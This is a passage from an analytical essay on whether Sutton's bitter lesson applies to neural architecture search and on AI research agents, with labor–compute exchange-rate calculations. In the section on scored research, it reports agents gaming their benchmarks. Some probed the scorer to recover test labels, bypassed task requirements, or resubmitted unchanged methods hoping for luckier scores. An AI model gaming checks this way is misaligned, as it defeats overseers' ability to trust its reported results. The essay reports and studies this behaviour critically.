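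His evidence from the records is weaker than it looks, because the model's size contributed an unknown amount to AmoebaNet's ImageNet record. His three stages also raise a problem for the searches of 2017 and 2018. NASNet's search, for example, only combined parts that people had supplied, so it belongs to the second stage. If the pattern holds, a more general method should have replaced it.

Sutton writes in his essay that, for good approximations of a complicated world, "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us." An ordinary network finds such approximations when training adjusts its weights. Someone could therefore follow his advice fully by training a fixed architecture on more data, even though the sentence can sound like an endorsement of architecture search.

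### Spending the computation on a plain network

Google could have spent the computation for each search on training a larger network of an existing design. A rough calculation shows when searching is the better choice. Let S be the computation for the search, u the computation to train the searched network once, and g the factor by which a plain network needs more training computation to be equally good. Each training run then saves (g − 1)u, so the search has paid for itself after n runs, where

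n = S / ((g − 1)·u).

For the Evolved Transformer, S was about 280 times u, and g was about 1.3. That gives n = 280 / 0.3, which is roughly 930 training runs of the same size or one run 930 times as large. Searching on small networks therefore becomes more attractive as the final training runs grow, as long as the advantage holds in large networks and people could not have achieved it by other means with fewer resources.

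In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested how much they could improve an image classifier without architecture search. Barret Zoph, first author of both of Google's early search papers, led the project with Irwan Bello. Better training methods alone raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 200-layer version of the original 2015 ResNet from 79.0 to 82.2 percent. Adding two small architectural changes that human designers had introduced by 2018, one of them SENet's side branches, raised it to 83.4 percent. Training methods accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain.

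Bello and colleagues then trained versions of different depth, width and image size and selected a family of networks called ResNet-RS. At similar accuracy, these trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPUs than EfficientNet, Google's partly searched family. In one pair of networks that both reached 84.0 percent accuracy, the ResNet had almost four times as many weights and used 1.8 times as much arithmetic, but each training step took 1.1 seconds, compared with 3.0 for the EfficientNet. EfficientNet relies on a kind of convolution that needs little arithmetic but a lot of data movement, which slows modern chips down. Its search had worked within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, and Bello and colleagues show that the number of operations is a poor guide to speed.

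A defender of search could fairly answer that Google had given the program the wrong score. The MnasNet search had already shown how to reward measured speed. But changing the score wouldn't fix a problem found by Bello and colleagues. When networks train for only 10 passes over the data, they found, making them wider is the best way to enlarge them, while at 350 passes making them deeper is clearly better. Short trials of small networks can therefore mislead a designer, and nearly all architecture searches depend on them.

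They recommend starting with a simple architecture that runs fast on the available hardware and training several sizes of it fully. In their view, skipping the architecture search saves enough computation to offset the full training runs. This is still a small search, but over three numbers instead of 10³⁶ designs.

This study is only partly a victory of computation over human knowledge. Early in their series of changes, the researchers lengthened training from 90 passes to 350, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points because the network began to memorize its training pictures. The extra computation helped only after they added techniques against memorization. People had invented most of these techniques, and the team had to tune them together. Bello and colleagues note that many of them matter less with very large datasets, so the bitter lesson should be clearer there.

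Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, ran an experiment of that kind at Google DeepMind. Vision Transformers cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Many researchers believed that they made better use of very large datasets than convolutional networks did. Smith and colleagues took NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021, left its architecture as it was, and trained it on about 4 billion labeled pictures. They varied the computation from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips, a factor of 275. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the error on held-out pictures fell along a straight line as computation grew. After further training on ImageNet, the largest network was about as accurate as the best Vision Transformers:

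| Network | Type | Core-hours before fine-tuning (estimates) | ImageNet accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | Vision Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Vision Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45 |

The best NFNet without the extra pictures had reached 86.8 percent. Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson," since computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network. However, they took the Transformers' accuracies from other papers, which used a slightly different collection of pictures, and NFNet suits this chip unusually well. They define a sensibly designed network as one that is expressive enough and keeps the training signal stable through the layers. Designing such a network also depends on a good deal of human work,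 since researchers had spent years learning how to keep the signal stable. The experiment shows that the choice between two good designs matters little at this scale, but it did not test how to get a good design.

Design could still save a useful amount of computation, and people found these savings without a large architecture search. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of convolution and attention that matched ViT-G/14 with 1.5 times less computation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents another convolutional network that competes with Vision Transformers, assembled from design choices that researchers had already examined one by one. A factor of 1.5 is small beside the 275-fold range in Smith and colleagues' experiment, but saving a third of the computation would still matter for the largest run in that range.

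### Searched rivals to the Transformer

Language models offer a better test, because Google's researchers used architecture search on the Transformer, the network that the whole field was scaling up. Its main component is attention, which lets each word draw on any other word in the text. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer began with a population of copies of the Transformer. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes the Evolved Transformer's main novelty as two parallel paths, one of convolution and one of attention. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), a search that cost about $1,250 found a network that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

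In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests on the Evolved Transformer and dozens of other variants, nearly all of them designed by people. They gave each variant about the same number of weights or operations as an ordinary Transformer with 223 million weights and kept all other settings fixed. Most variants brought no meaningful improvement.

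| Measure | Ordinary Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (trillions) | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Final loss (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| Summarizing news | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| Answering questions from memory | 23.02 | 24.07 |
| Translating English into German | 26.62 | 26.58 |

The Evolved Transformer used 11 percent fewer operations than the ordinary Transformer but completed 12 percent fewer steps per second, the same mismatch that hurt EfficientNet. It did better on two tasks, much worse at summarizing, and about the same at translating, the task its designers had used to show its advantage. Better settings might have helped it, but Narang and colleagues chose not to tune each variant because they think a useful improvement should work without tuning. When they did try 25 configurations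 of one human-designed variant, only two beat its first result, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer.

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) was a more ambitious attempt that searched over small programs built from basic functions such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these functions, but it could be built from them. The search scored each program by the perplexity its network reached within a fixed amount of training time, so a change that slowed each step could still improve the score if the network learned enough more from each step. The search tried about 25,000 programs.

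Such a space contains far less human knowledge than NASNet's. But 78 percent of random programs as long as a Transformer's broke down within five minutes of training. For that reason, So and colleagues filled the first population with copies of the Transformer. This moved the human knowledge from the search space to the starting point, and the search could change any of it.

It found a network with about a dozen changes, which the researchers then tested one at a time. Some made no difference, such as multiplying a set of values by −1.12. Others did harm, or helped only in small networks. Two changes gave most of the benefit. One adds a very short convolution inside attention, so that each word's values mix with those of the two words before it. The other concerns ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and squares its output:

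ReLU(x) = max(0, x), squared ReLU(x) = max(0, x)².

A programmer can add either change to an existing Transformer in a few lines. So and colleagues measured Primer's roughly fourfold saving in training computation on networks with 500 million weights. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third as much computation as a model similar to a version of GPT-3. They found that the savings increased with the size of the training run. If that holds generally, it is the best evidence that architecture search can produce the pattern Sutton describes, in which the advantage grows with scale.

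Independent evidence is less encouraging. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated Narang and colleagues' experiment with networks of 1.2 and 3 billion weights. They compared 19 modifications with a common baseline on 12 tests. Squared ReLU raised the average score from 48.29 to 48.78 percent, the fifth-best result of the 19. The gain was 2.36 times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the baseline, but with 19 modifications, about one would probably deviate by more than twice that standard deviation by chance. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained statistically significant, and squared ReLU was not one of them.

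The result does not refute Primer's fourfold saving. Zhao and colleagues tested only one of Primer's two changes, once, with a fixed amount of data. Their baseline also used a better activation function than the plain ReLU that Primer had improved on. Still, a saving over an old baseline matters much less if human designers have since achieved most of it in another way.

HybridNorm, one of the two improvements that survived the correction, normalizes values before attention but after the layer that follows attention. Primer's search found a similar arrangement in 2021, which So and colleagues reported helped only in some cases. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, HybridNorm worked at 1.2 billion weights, but at 3 billion training broke down in all three attempts, a failure that a search on small networks could not have detected.

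### Searched parts in current models

The companies with the strongest models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether architecture search was used to design them. Outsiders can examine the architectures of open models. Zhao and colleagues modeled their 2026 baseline on one of these, Meta's Llama 2, which is recognizably the 2017 Transformer with several parts replaced.

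One of these parts, SwiGLU, combines a human-designed gate, which multiplies two transformations of the same input, with Swish, a function found by search. Narang and colleagues trace Swish to *Searching for Activation Functions*, a 2017 paper by Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le. Their measurements also separate the effects of the gate and Swish. The final loss was 1.838 with plain ReLU and slightly worse, at 1.847, with Swish alone. Adding a gate lowered it to 1.803 with ReLU, 1.798 with neither function, and 1.789 with Swish. The gate accounts for most of the improvement, and Swish lowers the loss by about another 0.01.

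Researchers are still working on architecture search. In *CliffSearch* (2026), language-model agents propose and review changes, but the search for Transformer designs still starts from three architectures that people supplied.

As far as public evidence shows, computation that could have gone into searching for new architectures went mostly into training a fixed one on more data. This fits Sutton's essay well, because learning is one of the two methods it describes as scaling with computation. The Transformer may also have reduced the need for architecture search. NASNet's search selected which parts of a cell to connect, and those connections were the same for every image. A trained Transformer uses attention to compute which words to connect for each input, so ordinary training determines part of what a designer or a search would otherwise fix in advance.

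### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His first example was the convolutional network, one of deep learning's most celebrated successes. People designed its front end to recognize an object anywhere in the picture. He thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude."

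Brooks also argued that supposedly general methods only move human effort elsewhere. People now label enormous datasets, and for most problems someone has to design a suitable architecture and training procedure. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out, and proposed judging every solution by all the resources it requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy.

Sutton had already conceded that vision networks build in convolution. The best defense of his view is that convolution turned out to be unnecessary. Vision Transformers do without it, except when cutting the image into patches. In Smith and colleagues' comparison, ViT-g/14 took 120,000 core-hours and NFNet took 110,000 to reach nearly the same accuracy. At that scale, learning what convolution builds in did not take orders of magnitude more compute.

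Part of Brooks's point still holds, though. The comparison used billions of labeled pictures, and convolution is likely to help most when examples are scarce. People also designed attention, so replacing convolution with it didn't remove them from the process. At most, the reply shows that networks can work with less built-in knowledge about pictures.

Brooks's demand to count the total cost is a bigger problem for Dean than for Sutton. Sutton can admit that general methods take plenty of ingenuity and still claim that they perform best in the end. Dean proposed to save on expertise, so any expertise that a search needs elsewhere reduces the saving. Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing, which does threaten Sutton's argument. He wrote that some computer architects put the doubling time for a single chip at 20 years, up from one. Sutton's premise is about the price of computation,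 which specialized chips can also lower. Brooks anticipated this reply, writing that people have to design those chips too, often for one type of network.

### What would count as applying the lesson to design

Designing an architecture is a kind of discovery, so in principle the bitter lesson could apply to it. The searches of 2017 and 2018 are poor examples because they looked for good arrangements in spaces where, as later tests in DARTS's space showed, almost any arrangement does well. Evolution and the controller also seemed to level off at the same accuracy, which is how Sutton says methods with built-in knowledge behave.

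A convincing example of the bitter lesson would start from a space in which random designs usually fail, so that the search has something to discover. Its results would also keep improving with more computation. AutoML-Zero meets the first condition, but its programs beat only a very weak baseline. Primer comes closer, but it started from the Transformer, and people had to pick out the two useful changes afterwards.

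The decisive test would compare architecture search with a plain network given the same total computation. One team would use its whole budget to train the largest ordinary Transformer it could. The other would use a tenth of its budget on a search and the rest on training the resulting network, with an equally good training recipe. Both would then repeat this with 10 and 100 times the budget. If the second team won by more each time, the lesson would apply to design as well as to learning. If its lead stayed constant, architecture search would be a useful way to save money, and if the lead shrank, the first team would have been right to leave the architecture alone. None of the studies described here ran this comparison. So et al. measured how Primer's savings changed with the size of the training run, but they searched only once at full scale, so we can't tell from their results whether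 a larger search would have found a better network.

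## What AI research agents show about the exchange rate today

In the searches of 2016 to 2018, people listed the possible parts of a network and a program chose among them. Researchers have since used language models that can write code to make these choices. Such a model can read papers, program an architecture that no one listed in advance, start the training run, read the results and decide what to try next. Developers call a system that works like this for hours or days an agent.

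An agent could take over labor that the earlier searches left to people, such as defining the search space. But the agent runs on a large model, so its reasoning also costs money. In the formula for the average exchange rate, the computation for a search (C₂) now includes both the experiments and the agent's reasoning. The second part was presumably negligible for Zoph and Le's small controller.

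### How an agent differs from a controller

The controller learned only from scores, whereas an agent can investigate why a score is bad. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give an example in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes their work on agents at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models. When an idea fails because the gradients grow out of control, an evolutionary search may abandon that line of research. An agent can read the training log, correct the settings and rerun the experiment. In preliminary tests, their agents also did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. When the agents made their own plans, they first checked whether an idea's premise held by running experiments that needed little compute.

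Some systems combine the two methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, as an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests score them. AmoebaNet's earlier search made its changes at random. AlphaEvolve's developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

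### What Dean said in 2025

Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, returned to the subject in a February 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. He imagined asking a system to explore an idea from a paper, "but maybe let's try making it convolutional." The system would write the experimental code, and the researcher would review the code and tell the system to run it. Dean thought a lot of progress toward this was plausible within a year or two.

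Dean also described how Google improves its models. Researchers try many ideas on small models, test the good ones at medium scale and combine those that still work in the final recipe. Dean hoped they could do this "100 times faster" by "gently steering a more automated search process" instead of watching over each experiment. His factor of a hundred in 2017 had been the extra computation that would replace the expert, but by 2025 it was a speedup for experts who keep their jobs. This is closer to what Otkrist Gupta had hoped for in 2017.

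Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale. If "scale" means computation, those tests would use as much of it as 100 full-sized runs. The approach also works only if ideas rank in the same order on small models as on large ones, and Bello and colleagues had shown that rankings from short trials can be wrong. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, pointed out in the same interview that experiments at the largest scale would not speed up. He said laboratories run each of these once and then put brilliant people in a room to work out what happened.

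Dean gave a labor figure only for chips. Designing one takes 150 people 12 to 18 months, or 150 to 225 person-years. He hoped a few people with an automated search might do it instead, but he didn't estimate how much computation that would take.

Shazeer estimated that running a language model costs about a dollar per million tokens (words or parts of words), which he called at least a million times cheaper than hiring a software engineer. As with GPU-days, this compares only prices.

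### Architecture search with a language model

The closest successor to Google's early searches is ASI-ARCH, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while linear attention's grows only in proportion to the length. The search aimed to beat DeltaNet, a human-designed network.

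For each experiment, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others for variety, and notes from a library that the researchers distilled from about 100 papers. It writes a new design as code, and other models reject near-copies and faulty programs. The system then trains a small version with 20 million weights and passes any error messages to a debugging agent. The score gives equal weight to the improvement in training loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

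The system ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these with 340 million weights, called 105 of them state of the art at that size, and trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five averaged 52.01 percent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. All of this took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 833 GPU-days.

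Xu and colleagues report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But the number of designs above a fixed threshold would grow linearly even if the system learned nothing. About 6 percent of all proposals ended up among the 105 state-of-the-art designs. If every proposal had that same chance, there would be about 6 successes after 100 experiments and 60 after 1,000. The average loss and benchmark scores of the top 50 designs kept improving to the end, which is better evidence of learning, though the best 50 of a growing sample tend to improve under random sampling too. A comparison with random proposals, like the one Li and Talwalkar made for DARTS, would show how much the system had learned.

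The improvement is also uncertain. The best design leads DeltaNet by 0.97 points on the 14-test average, but the eight networks in the final comparison range from 54 to 63 percent on a single test of yes-or-no questions, a spread large enough to move that average by 0.65 points. All five finalists also train 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and need at least 40 percent more memory. Every network trained on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more in the time the finalists took.

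Xu and colleagues say only that designing one state-of-the-art architecture typically takes months of expert effort. If it takes three months and each of the 105 designs replaced that much work, the search saved 26 researcher-years at a rate of 32 GPU-days per researcher-year. The rate rises to about 3,300 if the whole search replaced the design of one good network. The second figure is more sensible because the designs are variations on one network and a user needs only one of them. Neither figure includes the language models' fees or the time people spent building the system.

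As Xu and colleagues say, the code ASI-ARCH can write is not confined to the fixed search spaces of earlier work, but the system still depends heavily on human designs. When they had a language model trace where the ideas came from, it attributed 52 percent to the library of papers, 38 percent to the system's own earlier experiments and 10 percent to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original invention was under 7 percent. The human work of preparing such a library may be disappearing, though. In a shorter test of 120 results, a library that GPT-5.5 had compiled worked about as well as the one people had curated.

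### Experiments that timed people

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents and human experts on the same tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it consists of seven research-engineering problems that both attempt under time limits. Later experiments have used much harder tasks but have been less careful about giving agents and people the same conditions.

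Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

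If a person could multiply the speed by 4 in every such session, a 52-fold speedup would take 2.85 sessions (since 4^2.85 ≈ 52), or 11 to 23 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because programmers usually make the easiest improvements first, and some people might never reach 52. The post gives neither the human hours needed for a 52-fold speedup nor the cost of Claude's runs, so it can't be used to calculate an exchange rate at equal quality. It does show very fast progress on a task that is scored by running time, as Dean's chip-placement program is.

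Wen and colleagues set their agents a more open problem, weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, many of which are wrong. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

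Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, which Anthropic says covers tokens and model training.

This comparison favors the agents in two ways. The researchers were tuning other people's methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had the researchers' code for the old methods from the start. The result has also been hard to transfer to other settings. The best idea worked on mathematics and programming data, but a second idea failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

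In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents with a larger group of people. The study covered ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user, and scored each on three to five benchmarks. For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way of retraining a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a recent Nvidia processor. On the human side, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors, after working for up to eight hours on each.

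The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had only one try. They wrote down an idea, others implemented it, and they never saw a result that might have helped them improve it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. Letting the researchers run experiments for 48 hours too would have been more informative.

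An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher earned $150 an hour. A full run of five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the H200s, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need a person to choose their research direction. They gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. But a few months earlier, Wen and colleagues had found that agents with assigned directions progressed much faster than agents without them. The agents without assigned directions soon all pursued the same few ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on a newer model and began with a literature survey, either of which could explain the different results.

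### One rate, with guesses

Wen and colleagues' experiment is the best basis for a rate in the form used for the 2017 searches, because it reports total cost and some human time. The agents began with code that two researchers had produced in 14 researcher-days, and raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. Dividing the $18,000 cost by those 14 days would not give the rate, because the agents improved on the researchers' work rather than replacing it. The rate depends on how long people would have needed to make the same improvement, which nobody measured.

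The table gives the rate for three guesses about that time. The last column converts the cost into 2019 GPU-days, using the cloud prices of $10 to $35 that Strubell and colleagues used for a P100.

| Human time for the same improvement | Cost per researcher-year saved | GPU-days per researcher-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| 14 researcher-days | $469,000 | 13,400 to 45,500 |
| Half a researcher-year | $36,000 | 1,000 to 3,500 |
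| Four researcher-years | $4,500 | 130 to 440 |

If people would have needed another 14 researcher-days to make the improvement, the agents cost about as much as a highly paid researcher and saved little or nothing. If people would have needed half a year, the agents cost roughly a tenth as much as the researcher. The middle guess gives a rate slightly below the 4,000 GPU-days for NASNet under the same assumption, so replacing a researcher-year this way did not take dramatically less computation than in 2017. However, the agents did more varied work than NASNet's controller, which filled in 50 choices. They read, programmed, designed experiments and interpreted the results.

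The table assumes that the agents needed no human labor (L₂ = 0), which is false. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into building test problems that the agents could not cheat on. If that took three researcher-months and the agents saved six, the net saving is a quarter of a researcher-year and the middle rate doubles to $72,000. The test problems can be reused for other agents, so the labor per experiment should fall.

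### When the result has to be a paper

All these experiments gave the agents a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving a different kind of data than it was trained on. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, processors for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

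The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken processor environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The research was much worse, and the authors rejected both papers, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. One described the agent's reasoning as "proof by example" because it had tested a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

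According to the records, each agent began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Other AI models reviewed the work and pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticized. The agents should have changed the experiments in response, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead.

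An exchange rate can't be calculated here because the agents never matched the quality that the human authors reached in months. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and 24 extra hours were not enough to fix either paper. The agents couldn't turn the additional computation available to them into better research, so a larger budget would not have helped them, though a better model might.

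Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They have released the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others can check the graders' judgments, and they plan to test newer models.

### The laboratories' own figures

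AI companies report much larger effects on their own research, but outsiders can't check most of these reports. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of their value.

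In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how long their work would have taken otherwise, and these employees may be biased because their company sells the model.

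One of Anthropic's examples shows why such gains are hard to convert into labor saved. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic describes it as work that nobody would otherwise have done. The fixes were useful but didn't save anyone four years of work, so L₁ in the formula is close to zero.

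Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the person had gone wrong, the figures show improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.

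OpenAI has made a similar claim about labor. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's capabilities and risks doesn't mention this.

### Which research has a score

In 2018, Dean made a good reward metric a condition for replacing human search with machine search. Results since then fit that condition well, as agents have done best where a program can measure success, for example by the speed of training code, the loss of a small network or the share of correct labels. Kirgis and colleagues list many more tasks of this kind, including competing on Kaggle and reproducing published results from their data and code. There is no agreed figure for how much of AI research consists of such tasks. Anthropic argues that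 most progress is incremental, and that Claude is now very good at scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open questions.

People are still needed even when research can be scored, because agents exploit weaknesses in the score. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Agents worked out correct labels by changing the prediction for a single test example and checking whether the score rose or fell. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak model's labels, as the task required. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

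Chen and colleagues had better defenses against cheating. Their agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, and a second AI model read the code of every method before it could run. The team still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods the team reports came from a cheating attempt.

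Even agents that don't cheat can damage abilities that the score omits or measures imprecisely. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The agents' best methods passed this check for all ten behaviors, yet instruction following got worse every time, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With only 200 test questions, the check could not detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. A person has to decide whether a more honest model that follows instructions less well is an improvement.

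Preparing the scores took little labor in that study because other research teams had already built most of the public benchmarks it used. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 answers to check that it measured the intended behavior. For ten behaviors with four to six benchmarks each, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items, or 33 to 50 hours at a minute per item, not counting benchmarks they rejected. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

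An AI reviewer might eventually score open-ended work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, which matched the human authors' judgment. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

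*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more serious difficulty for research on making AI systems safe. Much of this research consists of what the paper calls fuzzy tasks, where people struggle to tell good results from bad ones. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice. Counting the researcher-hours saved on such a project would be misleading, because no one could confirm that the agents' work was as good as the work it replaced.

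## What forecasts of automated research assume about labor and computation

Google's early searches and Anthropic's research agents each give an exchange rate between labor and computation for one mix of the two. The rate changes with the mix, and Dean's 2017 proposal to replace the expert with a hundred times the computation would have changed the mix enormously. Forecasts of automated AI research involve equally large changes in the opposite direction, because they add huge numbers of AI researchers to a limited supply of chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how well one input can replace another when the mix changes.

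### What it takes to do without the expert

The standard formula for combining two inputs is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is computation and L is research labor. Each is a multiple of its starting level, so K = 100 means 100 times the starting amount of computation. The weight a is the share of the starting budget that goes to computation if the budget is split to maximize output. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r).

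When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and the scarcer one limits output however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a team could in principle produce output with only one of them. When σ is exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a). Each input can replace almost all of the other, but output is zero if either is missing.

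The elasticity also determines how fast the marginal exchange rate gets worse:

marginal rate = ((1 − a)/a) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

If computation per researcher rises 100-fold, the computation needed to replace one more researcher-day rises 10,000-fold when σ is 0.5, 100-fold when σ is 1, and 10-fold when σ is 2.

We can test Dean's slide by setting a = 0.5, raising computation to K = 100 and keeping output at Y = 1. The formula then gives L^r = 2 − 100^r.

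- At σ = 0.5 (r = −1), 1/L = 1.99, so the team still needs half of its labor. Even unlimited computation would not reduce that any further.
- At σ = 1, L = 0.01, so the team needs a hundredth of its labor.
- At σ = 2 (r = 0.5), the right-hand side is negative, which means the team needs no labor at all. Four times the computation would already have been enough.

Removing the expert from the formula therefore assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labor and computation, σ, is above 1. Multiplying computation by 100 is just enough to replace the expert's labor when σ is about 1.18. If computation makes up only a fifth of the starting budget, σ has to be about 1.54.

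Replacing only part of the expert labor takes much less computation. If a tenth of the labor may remain, a hundredfold increase in computation is enough at σ = 0.83, where the inputs are complements. Dean told the founders that researchers would still choose problems and add ideas to the search space, so in practice he expected something closer to this case than to his slide.

### When AI supplies the labor

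Forecasters now ask what happens if AI provides abundant research labor while the computation for experiments stays the same. With the same weights and 100 times the labor, output grows by a factor of about 2 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 30 at σ = 2. When σ is below 1, output has an upper limit however much labor is added. If a is 0.5, that limit is 2^(−1/r) times the original output.

| σ | r | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with 100,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
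|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 25,000 | none |

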